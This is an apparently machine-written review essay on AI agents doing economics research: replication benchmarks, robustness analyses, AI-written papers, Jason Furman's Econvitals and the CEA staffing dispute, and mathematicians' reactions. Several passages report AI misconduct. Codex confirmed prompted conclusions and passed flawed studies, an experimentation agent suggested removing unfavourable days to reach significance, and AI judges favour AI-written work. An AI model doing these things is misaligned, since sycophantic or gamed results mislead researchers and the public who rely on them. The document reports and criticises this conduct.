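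Pressure also affects replication. The blog post *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 221 reproduction tasks from 54 papers, built by Alizadeh and an overlapping team. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a post on the same blog, reports that a prompt inviting confirmation raised Codex's accuracy on studies that do reproduce from 62.1% to 74.1%, but cut its detection of studies that don't from 90% to 60%.

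The leading prompt makes Codex's passes less reliable, though it can look like an improvement because most studies in a typical batch may be sound. Suppose 80 of 100 studies reproduce and 20 do not. With the neutral prompt, Codex would correctly pass about 50 studies and wrongly pass two, so about 4% of its passes would be wrong. With the leading prompt, it would correctly pass 59 and wrongly pass eight, so about 12% would be wrong. A journal that screened submissions with the leading prompt would accept more good papers but also more bad ones.

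These prompts were written for laboratory tests, but people write similar ones at work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps a company's employees run experiments that show randomly chosen users different versions of a product. In some sessions the agent suggested ways to make a result significant, such as removing the days with unfavourable readings. One user asked it to find any seven-day period in which the new version had a significant effect.

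A 30-day experiment contains 24 such periods. Four of them don't overlap, so if the new version does nothing and the days are independent, the chance that at least one of the 24 looks significant is at least 19% and could be as high as 71%. The usual threshold is supposed to hold that risk at 5%. The company now audits finished sessions for requests of this kind.

Economists face the same temptation. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 39% of economists regularly used coding agents, about twice the share among quantitative social scientists generally. The paper also proposes a remedy based on the executable code that agents leave behind. A human who tries 50 analyses and reports one may keep no record of the others, but statisticians can use an agent's code to detect such a search and correct for it.

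### Putting published findings through every reasonable analysis

The ability to produce many analyses with little effort makes selective reporting easier, but as *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) points out, it also lets researchers measure how much a conclusion depends on choices that readers never see. Gao and Xiao did this for ten published studies from a management journal. Seven were about information systems, two about finance and one about economics, though all used research designs familiar to economists.

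One agent listed every analytical choice it could find in a study. A second judged which options were defensible before anyone had seen a result. A third ran the combinations of those options, and a fourth reviewed the code. The agents reproduced the main estimate of every paper, then produced 1,755 alternative estimates in total. A finding "survived" an alternative analysis if the estimate had the published direction and was still statistically significant.

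| Study | Same direction as published | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Paper D, first outcome | 99% | 78% |
| Paper A | 100% | 30% |
| Paper C | 95% | 3% |
| Paper H | 77% | 0% |
| Paper E | 22% | 0% |

Paper C shows how a result can keep its direction and lose its significance. The problem there was clustering, which concerns how many independent observations a study really has. Suppose a policy reaches five of ten cities and a researcher has data on 1,000 people in each. People in the same city share employers, schools and local news, so they are not 1,000 separate pieces of evidence about the policy. If the correlation between two residents of the same city is ρ, the variance of the estimate is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of about

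1 + (1,000 − 1)ρ

With a correlation of only 0.05, that factor is about 51, and the margin of error is about seven times as wide as the simple formula suggests. The 10,000 people provide about as much information as 200 independent ones. The agents judged that Paper C treated its data as more independent than it was.

The published text mostly omitted the choices most able to overturn a finding. In five of the ten papers, the authors said a result was robust in some respect, but their own data did not support this. Gao and Xiao don't regard any of this as evidence of misconduct, and they kept the papers anonymous. The sample is too small and too deliberately chosen to show how much of economics would survive the same test. An AI agent decided which analyses were valid and which significance test was binding, and a good econometrician might disagree with some of its decisions.

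In their code review of the ten papers, the reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to block the results. One implementing agent had labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test. Another had built a placebo test (a check for an effect where there should be none), but the true effect contaminated it. Both errors would have produced plausible numbers, and the reviewing agent caught both before the human researchers looked. For a typical paper, the agents took about three hours and cost $56.

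### AI-written papers against published ones

Project APE, short for Autonomous Policy Evaluation, tests AI on writing a whole paper. David Yanagizawa-Drott launched it at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab because governments never rigorously evaluate most of their policies. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes how Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, comes up with an idea, fetches real data from public sources, writes the analysis and drafts the paper. Eleven models from seven companies rank the ideas, review the drafts and audit the code, and Claude revises in response. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) counts 651 papers written this way without human guidance.

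Each paper then enters a tournament against articles from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. *Project APE*, a catalogue entry on the system, says the ranking uses TrueSkill, a method Microsoft developed for online games. A paper's rating rises when it wins a comparison, and rises more against a strong opponent. The judge is not told which paper came from an AI. The February account *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) adds that the organisers swap the order of the two papers in case the judge favours whichever it reads first.

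The judge, however, is an AI model. It was Gemini 3 Flash in February and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in the catalogue entry, both among Google's smaller models. Hong found that models rated their own output above better human work, and using a judge from a different company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The papers also go through rounds of AI review before the tournament, so the system may get better at passing AI review without getting better at identification. A win means that Gemini rated one paper above another. A specialist would have to examine the comparison behind the paper's estimate to find out whether the estimate is right.

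### Proofs in economic theory

Economic theorists can use AI's mathematical results directly when a problem in economics has the same form as one in mathematics. OpenAI's November algorithm for linear programming, for example, also settles a question about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

Take a penalty kick. Suppose the kicker scores 40% of the time if both players go left and 50% if both go right. She scores 80% if she goes left and the goalkeeper right, and 90% the other way round. If she goes left with probability *p*, she scores with probability 90 − 50*p* percent against a goalkeeper who goes left, and 50 + 30*p* percent against one who goes right. She wants the highest scoring rate *v* that she can guarantee, so she has to

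maximise *v*, subject to *v* ≤ 90 − 50*p* and *v* ≤ 50 + 30*p*

with *p* between 0 and 1. The best choice is *p* = ½, which guarantees 65% whatever the goalkeeper does. The goal and the limits are simple sums, so this is a linear programme, and every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves can take the same form. The new algorithm can therefore solve such a game in a number of arithmetic steps that depends only on how many moves the players have, not on how many digits are in the payoffs.

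That is a real theorem about games, but it covers only a small part of economics. Buyers and sellers can both gain from a trade, so most markets are not zero-sum. Linear programming does not in general find the equilibria of games in which both sides can gain.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) is closer to a theorist's daily work. It documents three ways of doing economic theory with a language model, which differ in how they verify the mathematics. Claude Opus 4.8 does the derivations in all three, and in one of them a second model, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, looks for errors in the proof. The output that looked most finished was the least verified, and its clear writing hid the lack of any check. Many readers of the October release in mathematics found the reverse, that an unclear manuscript can hide a correct proof.

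*Theorist Toolbox* also finds that the models can carry out a derivation but cannot yet assess the economic significance of the result. A model can prove what follows from an assumption about buyers without detecting that the assumption has removed everything interesting about the market. This is one author's account of a working method, with no human comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the replication trial. But it is consistent with Epoch's finding that newer models struggle to identify which result matters.

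### Where the failures lie

Goldsmith-Pinkham's distinction between production, verification and judgement helps to compare tests that otherwise have little in common.

| Test | Models | What AI did well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2024 or earlier | Matched people at reproduction when assisting them | Production when working alone; verification |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5 | Estimates close to people's | Judgement, when the user wanted one answer |
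| Gao and Xiao | Mainly Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Ran and reviewed many analyses cheaply | Judgement about what to measure |
| *Theorist Toolbox* | Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 | Derivations | Judgement about economic meaning |
| Hong | Six, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Data-centre analysis, at a contractor's level | Judgement about ideas and key findings |

AI's failures in producing research look the most dated. In the replication trial, AI working alone reproduced 37% of results, whereas the 2026 agents reproduced a whole study once they had its code. One study is not enough to measure the improvement, but coding and data analysis were also among the best models' strongest tasks in Epoch's October round.

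The evidence on verification is mixed. People with an AI assistant found fewer major errors in the older trial, but Gao and Xiao's reviewing agents found serious ones before people did. The newer models and the way the work was organised may each explain part of the difference. Gao and Xiao never let an agent check its own code, and they stopped the process until someone had dealt with each serious error. When they only asked agents to comment on one another's reports, the disagreements remained.

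Failures of judgement appear in tests of both older and newer models. Since the experiments by Gao and Xiao and by Alizadeh and colleagues, Anthropic has released Opus 5.5, which shared the top place on Epoch's capabilities index in October. It may not behave as Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did. But Hong found related weaknesses in the strongest models available in November, though the jump from 65% to 82% suggests that these weaknesses are shrinking fast in at least one company's models.

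### What a graded task leaves out

In a controlled test, someone has already chosen the question, because a grader has to know roughly what a good answer looks like. The organisers usually supply the data too. In ordinary research, an economist may spend months persuading a tax office to release data, or learn from talking to an official that a variable does not mean what its label suggests.

Tests can also understate what AI contributes. Epoch's models had one attempt and no help, but an economist whose run returned nothing, as 22% did, could tell the model to raise the limit and try again. Human employees' first drafts also come back with corrections, so requiring finished work on a first attempt is a hard test. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a failed output can still be useful if finding and fixing its mistakes takes less time than doing the work from scratch.

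The tests also change as AI improves. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its October evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. If all tasks counted equally, restoring this one with a perfect score would raise an average of 65% on the other 11 to about 68%.

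## What economists have made with AI, and the dispute over White House staff

In 2026 several economists tried using AI for projects they had chosen themselves, and could step in when something went wrong. These projects are closer to ordinary work than a graded test is, but nobody has graded the results. The largest is Jason Furman's website Econvitals, which also started an argument about how many economists a president needs.

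### Econvitals

Furman opened the site to the public on 23 October. It began as a dashboard for his own use, and he later extended it for friends, according to EconoTimes' *Jason Furman Says Econvitals System Has More Than 500,000 Lines of Code* (2026). It has about 790 charts and its own estimates of GDP and underlying inflation. The charts use data from some 110 sources, such as statistical agencies, central banks and household surveys, and software redraws them when new figures come out. The site is free, as are the emails available to subscribers, which include daily, weekly and monthly briefings and a short note within minutes of a data release.

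Furman built most of this with Claude in the five months before the launch, and used OpenAI's Codex for some of the cross-checking. Two Harvard College students joined him in September. Irwin said that no single part of the site is especially new, but that most economic analysis isn't either. Two days after the site opened, Chinn (2026) called it the new "go to" website in *EconVitals*, a post on the blog Econbrowser, and added it to the links for his students.

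One of the tools, Econvitals' *Fedspeak Tracker*, automates work that analysts at banks and consultancies have long done by hand for paying clients. A language model reads Federal Reserve officials' public statements and scores each official from hawkish (leaning towards higher interest rates) to dovish (leaning towards lower ones). The scoring rules are fixed, so a change in an official's score should reflect a change in what the official said. There is no true score to compare these with, but someone could test them indirectly by checking whether they predict how the officials later vote.

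Furman also asked what the site would have cost to build without AI. Econvitals (2026) published Claude's answer. At launch the site had about 484,000 lines of code. A programmer finishes something like 25 lines a day over a whole project, including meetings and debugging, so that much code would take one person 84 years. AI writes wordier code than people do, so Claude also estimated the time piece by piece and got 45 years. After allowing for changes of plan, its best guess was 85 years, with a range of 50 to 150, and a labour cost of about $20 million. Irwin wrote of a far smaller effort, with thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget, whereas 85 years of work is roughly 150,000 hours.

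Even a correct figure would not show that AI had replaced 50 employees. Without AI, a professor would have built a much smaller free website, or none, rather than raise $20 million for it. Most of the work that went into Econvitals was therefore probably additional rather than taken from other people, although Fed watchers with paying clients may disagree.

### How accurate the site is

No human checks most of what appears on Econvitals before publication. According to its sign-up page, Claude writes everything except Furman's occasional posts, unless otherwise noted. Furman has not examined the code either. He recalled that "it was all vibe coded", meaning he described what he wanted and let the AI write the program. About a fifth of the code is automated tests, which catch some mistakes but not a wrong idea about what to measure.

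Furman nonetheless told Irwin that AI tools are now better than any human on matters of fact "if done properly", and that the output is "completely reliable" when agents check the facts. He attributed stories of AI making things up to old models or incompetent users. Irwin also found the emails accurate. But neither gave a count of errors, and an expert who finds nothing wrong in a few briefings can conclude only that errors are not very common.

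A research assistant could do a better check in a few days by drawing 300 figures at random from a few months of briefings and comparing each one with the official release. If all 300 were right, the error rate would very probably be below 1%, because at a rate of 1% or more, the chance of finding no errors would be about 5% or less.

It would not show whether a briefing had led with the right number. EconoTimes reports that the economist Brad DeLong used the site to make this point in an essay of 27 October. He thinks AI may make figures and summaries easier to assemble, and that deciding which of them deserve attention would then matter more.

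### From a prompt to a paper

Furman built his other system, Paperwright, in August to test how far AI can get with a whole economics paper when people hardly help. As he explains in *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, someone types in a topic, often a single line, and nobody touches the work after that. Claude looks for a question worth asking, reads the literature and gathers data. It then writes a plan for analysing the data and time-stamps it before it has any results, so that nobody can quietly change the test afterwards to get a better answer.

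Next, Claude runs the analysis, writes the paper and puts it through simulated peer review with blind referees. Finally, it checks every number, quotation and citation against its source. If Claude can't trace a number, the paper does not go out. The finished paper comes with its scripts and a list of data sources so others can rerun the analysis. Furman says the whole process takes two to ten hours.

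On the morning of 18 November, Jason Furman gave an AI a one-sentence prompt about the effects of Britain's minimum wage on jobs, incomes and poverty. Three hours later he had a 90-page paper. In the meantime, he says in the podcast *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), "I taught a class and had lunch." The host, Scott Wallsten, who had used agents for his own study of research assistants, said that even a year earlier such a paper would have taken a trained economist and probably an assistant several months.

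Furman has put five of the papers online with the prompts that produced them. One is about whether electricity gets more expensive when a county gets its first data centre. No public register lists opening dates, so Claude dated the first data centre in 182 American counties from the air-pollution permits that data centres need for their backup diesel generators. It compared prices there with prices in counties that did not have a data centre yet, and found no detectable change for households over the following six years. The estimate was a fall of about 0.4%, but the most cautious version of the analysis was consistent with anything from a fall of 5% to a rise of 4.5%. A 4.5% rise would add nearly $7 to a monthly bill of $150.

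The paper has another weakness, which Claude partly acknowledges in its summary. Claude built each county's price from the prices of the utilities that serve it. A utility often charges the same rates in several counties, so a data centre in one county may raise prices in the next, and a comparison between the two would miss the increase. After two rounds of simulated refereeing, the summary still lists an estimate by utility as work to be done.

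The prompt Claude was given for this paper was about 200 words long. It included the question, the comparison group, the idea of using generator permits, the names of the statistical methods, and a note that a precise finding of no effect would count as a result. These are most of the choices that Goldsmith-Pinkham would call judgement. The paper is good evidence that AI can carry out a detailed research design in an afternoon, but much weaker evidence that it can think of one. The minimum-wage paper, which was produced from a one-sentence prompt, is a better test of that.

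Another of the five papers reached a different result from the one its prompt had predicted. When the US government borrows more, it has to sell more bonds and may have to pay more interest to find buyers. The prompt proposed that this extra cost rises when foreign governments hold a smaller share of the bonds and private investors a larger one. Claude planned to test this with surprises in the Treasury's announcements, but found that the Treasury signals its plans so clearly that there are hardly any, and it reported the failure of the test in full. In its final model, the extra cost falls by between zero and 37% as the foreign governments' share falls. That makes economic sense, since these governments buy much the same amount whatever the interest rate, while private investors buy more when it rises. The daily data were not enough to determine the size of the effect.

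### Furman's verdict on the papers

Furman calls the papers "decent", the briefings "very good" and the blog posts "excellent", giving lower grades to work that depends more on new ideas. In October he told Irwin that AI is still less creative and exciting than the best humans, and better at routine analysis than at groundbreaking ideas. Irwin thought none of the papers would get a young economist tenure, but found them remarkably competent for so little human effort.

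Furman's statements about the papers' accuracy don't quite agree. "Any idiot could write 300 papers a year now," he told Irwin, and said they would be factually correct. But he warns on the page where he publishes the papers that nobody has verified or reviewed them, that they may contain mistakes and that they don't represent his views. Both statements could be true if every figure matches its source and the mistakes are in the reasoning, as in a study that left out how long people had been unemployed. Paperwright's last stage checks figures, quotations and citations. The simulated referees are the main protection against a bad comparison, and they may share the bias towards AI output that Hong found.

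Five papers are also too few to estimate an error rate. Suppose specialists read all five and found no serious mistake. A system that got 45% of its papers badly wrong would still have about a 5% chance of producing five sound ones. Furman could also choose which papers to post, so the five may not be typical.

### An updated study, and tools in two federal offices

Jonathan Portes's update of his migration study is a smaller but in some ways more useful case, because someone had already done the study without AI. Judging by Stenlund's summary, a few weeks with AI replaced the help of a part-time researcher, at least for this update.

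The comparison is still rough, because an update is easier than the original. The person doing the update has already made the hard decisions about which workers to compare and which data to trust. Portes might have needed less help the second time even without AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham found his mortgage study easy to rebuild for the same reason. It would help to know how many hours the researcher worked on the original, and whether Portes found mistakes in the AI's work.

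Casey Mulligan, who served on the CEA in Donald Trump's first term and is now chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, reports the opposite. In an X post that Irwin quotes, he wrote that he had built AI tools at two federal offices. Both could then do research better and faster, he said, and "we needed more economists rather than fewer" because other people wanted more of what the offices produced. He sees the same pattern in small businesses.

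Mulligan gave no numbers, and he was describing his own tools. His case and Portes's are compatible, because each project may need fewer people while an office that takes on many more projects needs more people overall. The net effect on staffing depends on how much more research people want when it gets cheaper.

### A study for every side of an argument

Wallsten asked Furman how anyone will decide which studies to believe if every side in a debate can produce a competent-looking one overnight. An early example came in the weeks around the November midterm elections. Kelkar (2026) reports in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that an anonymous author used two AI agents, one based on Claude and one on ChatGPT, to redo research by the Berkeley economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, and a third agent to check the results. The author posted a summary listing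 a number of problems, but no data or code.

Tyler Cowen linked to the audit on his widely read blog. Zucman called this a hit job and Cowen a "merchant of doubt", and argued that science does not work this way. Whatever the merits of the original papers, he had a point about the audit, because readers could not tell whether the errors the agents reported were real. Furman's papers come with their scripts, so anyone who doubts a paper can at least inspect how it was produced.

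An unpublished audit is also easy to present as alarming, because a search for discrepancies usually finds some. Schwartz and colleagues ran an AI workflow on the data and code behind 4,452 published economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%). A discrepancy can be anything from a rounding difference in an appendix to a mistake that overturns the paper. Someone who wanted to discredit an economist could truthfully report that AI had found problems in the economist's work without saying how serious the problems were.

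### Furman's case for a staff of ten

When Econvitals opened, Furman told Irwin that if he were running the CEA today and had to choose between 20 staff who had or were working towards PhDs and the AI systems now available, he "would somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". Many economists objected, including friends and former colleagues. On 1 November he published a long reply, saying he regretted choosing such a provocative example. 凤凰网 describes this as a softer position. The reply was softer in tone, but in it Furman wrote that his remark about 20 staff "may have understated the case" and estimated that ten people could do most of the work of 35.

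Furman bases his argument on how people spend their day. A junior economist at the CEA mostly analyses data and writes at a computer, then emails the result to whoever needs it. The chair mostly attends meetings, briefs the president, testifies to Congress, gives speeches and talks to academics. AI can do much of the junior's job but little of the chair's. Furman thinks AI could not do about 5% of his own old junior job under President Clinton, including fetching a new tie for Joseph Stiglitz, then the chairman, who had spilled something on his. Some critics had suggested that the chair might be easier to replace than the staff. Furman thinks this would be fair but is wrong. He thinks he was no smarter or better as chair than as a junior, but had different tasks.

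In Furman's account, seniority does not protect anyone from AI. He worked twice at the National Economic Council (NEC). Like the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), it advises the president on economics, and the two hire similar young people. The NEC manages how the White House arrives at a policy and gets it through Congress, and its junior staff run meetings, build coalitions and work with many different offices. He therefore expects most of them to be safer than CEA economists with decades more experience. Measures of how exposed an occupation is to AI would probably miss this difference, because both groups have the same degrees and much the same job titles.

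The claim extends well beyond junior staff. If AI did 95% of the work of the CEA's ten or so juniors, it would save about nine and a half posts. To cut the staff from 35 to ten, it would also have to do about 60% of the work of the other 25, including the senior economists and the chair's own office. Furman supports the estimate for juniors with a detailed account of his own first job. For the rest, he relies on his general knowledge of the council. He knows it well, but nobody has tried to run it with ten people.

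He claims only that the idea is "not so obviously wrong". He also distinguishes between whether AI could reproduce what the council did in his time and what such a council should do in future. He considers the second question more important, and there the issue is whether AI should replace people even where it could.

### Who stops a bad idea

Claudia Sahm wrote her Bloomberg column, which tells the story of the $400 question, in reply to Furman. According to 凤凰网, she accuses him of putting the council's tasks ahead of its mission, which is to give the president objective economic advice. Sahm thinks the most important part of that mission is stopping bad ideas. She gives the example of Kenneth Arrow, who worked on the CEA's staff in the 1960s and later won a Nobel Prize. Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo there against a plan to widen the Panama Canal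 with atomic bombs.

Sahm writes that people point out bad ideas but AI models tend not to. The evidence is mixed. Claude Code usually gave Alizadeh and colleagues the conclusion they had told it to look for, but Claude contradicted the prompt in Furman's paper on government bonds. A chair could have an agent attack every proposal before it reached the president, but only if the chair wanted criticism.

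Sahm's argument is strongest here. The council's chair and other members are political appointees, and presidents choose them partly because they share the president's outlook. Many of the staff economists are on leave from a university or on loan from the Federal Reserve or another department. They have less to lose by saying no, and in Sahm's experience they say it more often. A full council has three members, who make up about 9% of a staff of 35 but would make up 30% of a staff of ten. Furman answers that the remaining people would talk constantly to economists elsewhere in the administration and outside it, partly to have their ideas challenged. That would help, but those economists could object only to plans they had heard about.

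Arrow's memo is a weaker argument for keeping junior staff, because by the 1960s he was one of the best-known economic theorists in the world. Sahm bases her case for junior staff on her years of working with them at the CEA and the Fed. She writes that people who have not yet absorbed every doctrine of economics are often the best at seeing that something is off, and that usually they just give a puzzled look that makes everyone think again.

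If she is right, the council would lose the puzzled look if it divided the job as Furman does, giving the data work to AI and the meetings to senior people, because that look comes from someone who has just spent three days with the data. How often such a look has improved a policy is unclear. People remember the times when a junior was right, but nobody has counted the mistakes that everyone in the room missed.

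Sahm's other main example is the $400 question. She describes the work on it as a creative process that used ideas from everyone on the team. The example doesn't show what ten people with AI would have told the president. They would have had fewer colleagues to think with but could have tested many more explanations.

Sahm and Furman agree on more than the headlines suggest. Sahm recalls that the council never had enough time to finish its contribution to the president's nightly briefing book, and that haste led to mistakes. One of her own still bothers her, because people read an error by the CEA as political spin. She thinks AI could free up time, provide another round of checks and help research reach new audiences. She also accepts Furman's point that having young economists mind robots all day would waste public money and talent. In 凤凰网's version of the column, she writes that "the president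 deserves a better CEA, not a smaller one," and she concludes that the council should redesign the young economists' jobs.

### Reading the room

Jared Bernstein objects because he thinks the council's advice has to suit its readers. In a White House, he wrote, "the human skill of reading-the-room is paramount", and he expects AI to remain bad at it, though he admits he is far from an expert on AI.

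Furman would agree that somebody has to gauge the people in the room, and he never proposed sending an AI to the meetings. He and Bernstein disagree about how many people need to attend. If a senior economist tells Claude after a meeting that the president is going to Iowa and will face questions about farm incomes, Claude can write a memo that takes this into account. Bernstein's point is therefore a much weaker argument against a council of ten than against a council without people, which nobody has suggested.

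This would matter more if ten people could not cover the meetings that 35 used to. Furman told Irwin that such contact was only "a fraction" of what the council did. As chair, he could judge that well for his own work, but less well for his staff's, because he did not hear most of their corridor conversations.

Faster research led to a need for more economists in Mulligan's offices, which suggests another reason to doubt that the CEA would shrink. If the council could answer a question in an hour, the rest of the White House might send it many more questions. But its main client is the president, who has limited time to read memos. A department that deals with hospitals, insurers and patients across the country has more room to find new uses for economists.

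### Who trains the next economists

Furman, Sahm and Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, all worry about where senior economists will come from if nobody hires juniors. Sahm thinks the loss of junior jobs would damage economic policy as well as young people's careers. After listing what Furman's former staff went on to do, she said, "That's what '20 staff' become." Wong finds it "very, very empowering" that a senior person with an idea no longer has to depend on anyone. But she also imagines, in what she calls sci-fi speculation, a future in which experts grow old, too few young ones replace them, and AI ends up supplying the ideas. She thinks social policy should address this danger now.

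Patrick Harker, who was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia for a decade, describes the problem as the loss of a subsidy. The title of Harker's *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (2026) goes on to say that AI has "just cut the subsidy". The subsidy is the routine work that junior employees do while they learn. Suppose a junior economist costs an employer $100,000 a year, produces analysis worth $80,000, and learns skills that will be worth another $30,000 to the employer later. The employer gains $10,000 by hiring her. If AI can produce the same analysis for $5,000, her analysis saves the employer only $5,000. Including the $30,000 from her training, she is then worth $35,000 to the employer and still costs $100,000.

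The case for hiring her is weaker still if she leaves. Many of the CEA's junior staff go on to a PhD after a year or two, so the council gets little of the later benefit of their training. It hired them for their analysis but also trained them for the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the universities, which paid nothing for it. An employer in that position has no reason to keep the posts once a machine does the analysis, even if the training is worth far more than $100,000 to the country.

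Furman told Bloomberg, according to ПРАЙМ's summary of the interview, that the loss of junior work could push universities such as Harvard to become more professional in what they teach. He said students would have to get much better at working with AI and at recognising where human judgement, creativity and dealing with people still matter. He tells his undergraduates to find something more distinctive to offer than repackaged data.

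This is sensible advice to a student, but it would move the cost of training from the employer to the student. Students usually pay to learn, whereas a junior at the CEA earns a salary while learning. A university would also find it hard to reproduce some of what Furman got from the job, such as the mentorship of Stiglitz and Yellen and the pressure of writing for people about to make a decision.

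Neale Mahoney, an economist at Stanford, thinks older economists are responsible for building organisations in which people and AI complement each other. At the CEA, that might mean keeping a few junior staff who work beside senior staff, check and question the AI's output, and sit in on meetings. Furman says he could not defend a post when AI can do most of the work. He could defend it as training, though, if the government were willing to pay for training openly instead of hiding it in the cost of producing memos.

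Nobody knows yet whether junior economists would learn as much from checking an AI's analysis as their predecessors did from producing their own. At least 16 years passed between Furman's work for Stiglitz and his own appointment as chair, so if employers train today's beginners badly, the resulting shortage of senior economists might not be obvious until the 2040s.

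## How widely mathematicians and economists share the unease

Everyone who argued about Furman's staff of ten chose to do so in public. Most economists and mathematicians have published nothing about what AI means for their own work, and those who have may not be typical. Suppose one mathematician in five is deeply unsettled and eight times as likely as a calmer colleague to write about it. Two-thirds of the published opinions would then come from unsettled people, although four-fifths of the profession is fairly calm. Published opinions can also understate the unease, since a frightened doctoral student looking for a first job has good reason to keep quiet. How people came to be included in each collection of opinions therefore matters, as well as how many there are.

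### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 Fields Medal winners published the open letter that Cowen and Gans replied to. Terence Tao, one of the 25, writes in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that the letter grew out of about a week of discussion among the signatories, who thought the matter too urgent for wider consultation.

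The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new methods along the way. Other mathematicians then spent a long time discussing and simplifying the proof, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. AI can now produce the proof without new methods or the work of discussing and simplifying it.

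The medallists also object that companies rush to announce results before anyone has written them up properly or credited earlier work. They worry about training too. Mathematicians often give students problems that will develop their skills, and people in many professions have learned to ask new questions by spending years producing answers. If a machine produces the answers, people miss out on that learning. Furman and Sahm have much the same worry about junior economists. The medallists do not reject AI, which they think could deepen and speed up the study of mathematics.

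By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed the letter, according to one of the replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians. That is a lot for five days, but nobody knows how many people read the letter and decided not to sign. Tao's change of mind is more informative, because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years, so a general dislike of technology can't explain his protest. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier. He now called it "that infamous advertisement".

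Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, didn't sign the letter, but he agrees that mathematicians face a crisis. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that the letter treats one mathematical temperament as the right one. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a way to do it, while others solve problems in order to understand. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both.

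AI has also removed one of the main reasons for Gowers's own research. His group at Cambridge has been trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. Language models now prove such theorems without those insights, though he still finds the question interesting. A count of signatures would wrongly class him as untroubled.

The two replies in Proofs and Prompts are more critical. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems that solve mathematics problems, thinks the medallists' objections will seem less convincing over time. He argues that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have changed before, and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand. If some celebrated problems turn out to be fairly easy for a machine, he would count that as a discovery. M. Levent Doğan,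 a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they are too easy on their own profession, because universities were judging people by their lists of publications long before AI could add to them.

### A profession that rewarded theorems

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, had made a similar complaint in April. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) starts from the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis argues that the profession nevertheless rewarded theorems. He jokes that definitions earn no points, explaining things counts against you, and the best jobs always go to whoever proved the hardest theorems.

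Bessis's main example is his own career. One of his two best theorems takes only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He never submitted the paper to a journal, but its definitions ended up in a 700-page book. He also used one of them to solve a well-known conjecture, and it was the solution that permanently raised his standing. He calls the version of himself who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the better mathematician who wrote the definitions.

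If he is right, AI is taking over the part of the job that the profession chose to reward. Mathematicians could keep most of what makes their subject valuable and still lose the system that gave them careers in it. He also describes once announcing a theorem at the bottom of a conference slide, without a written proof, in the hope that a younger mathematician would develop it. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's incentive to write it up. A company that announces 372 results at once, as in the October release, could remove that incentive on a far larger scale, unless universities start to reward people for explaining what a machine has proved.

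One person's career can't show how most departments make decisions. But Doğan independently describes the same incentives, and both accounts predate the October release, so neither was made up to console people about it.

The argument is harder to apply to economists, because many of them have clients outside their own field. A finance ministry that asks how much a new tax will raise wants a reliable figure. It will pay for economists' understanding mainly if it improves the figure or helps when something unexpected happens. Such a client may not mind if AI supplies the answer without economists working through the problem themselves.

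### The Association for Human Mathematics

A smaller group of mathematicians takes a harder line. They launched the Association for Human Mathematics in the same week as the declaration, but had begun planning it before the Navier–Stokes news. Members promise not to work for, advise or publicize commercial AI companies, and not to publish mathematical text written by an AI model. They may still use AI models in their research, but 532 of the 808 people on the association's *Members* page have joined an "AI-free caucus" whose members do not.

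The day after the October release, the group published a reply, now in the Association for Human Mathematics' *Statements* (2026). "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," they wrote, and they called publishing over 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. They also accused OpenAI of ignoring its own mathematical advisers, who had said leading AI companies should not test advanced problems on internal models.

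Aaronson noted that people on social media had widely mocked the sentence about not asking. He compared it to G. H. Hardy asking who had told Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician Hardy brought to Cambridge, to prove all these strange identities. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks new theorems should be proved only on request. It is less effective against the complaint about quantity, because Hardy could read what Ramanujan sent him. Aaronson added that the association's members speak for themselves, not for all mathematicians. But he shares some of their distrust and wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to behave better.

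In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics' communications group also wrote on 20 November that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, which answered the doubt about its correctness but not the concern that nobody understood it.

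### First reactions to the October release

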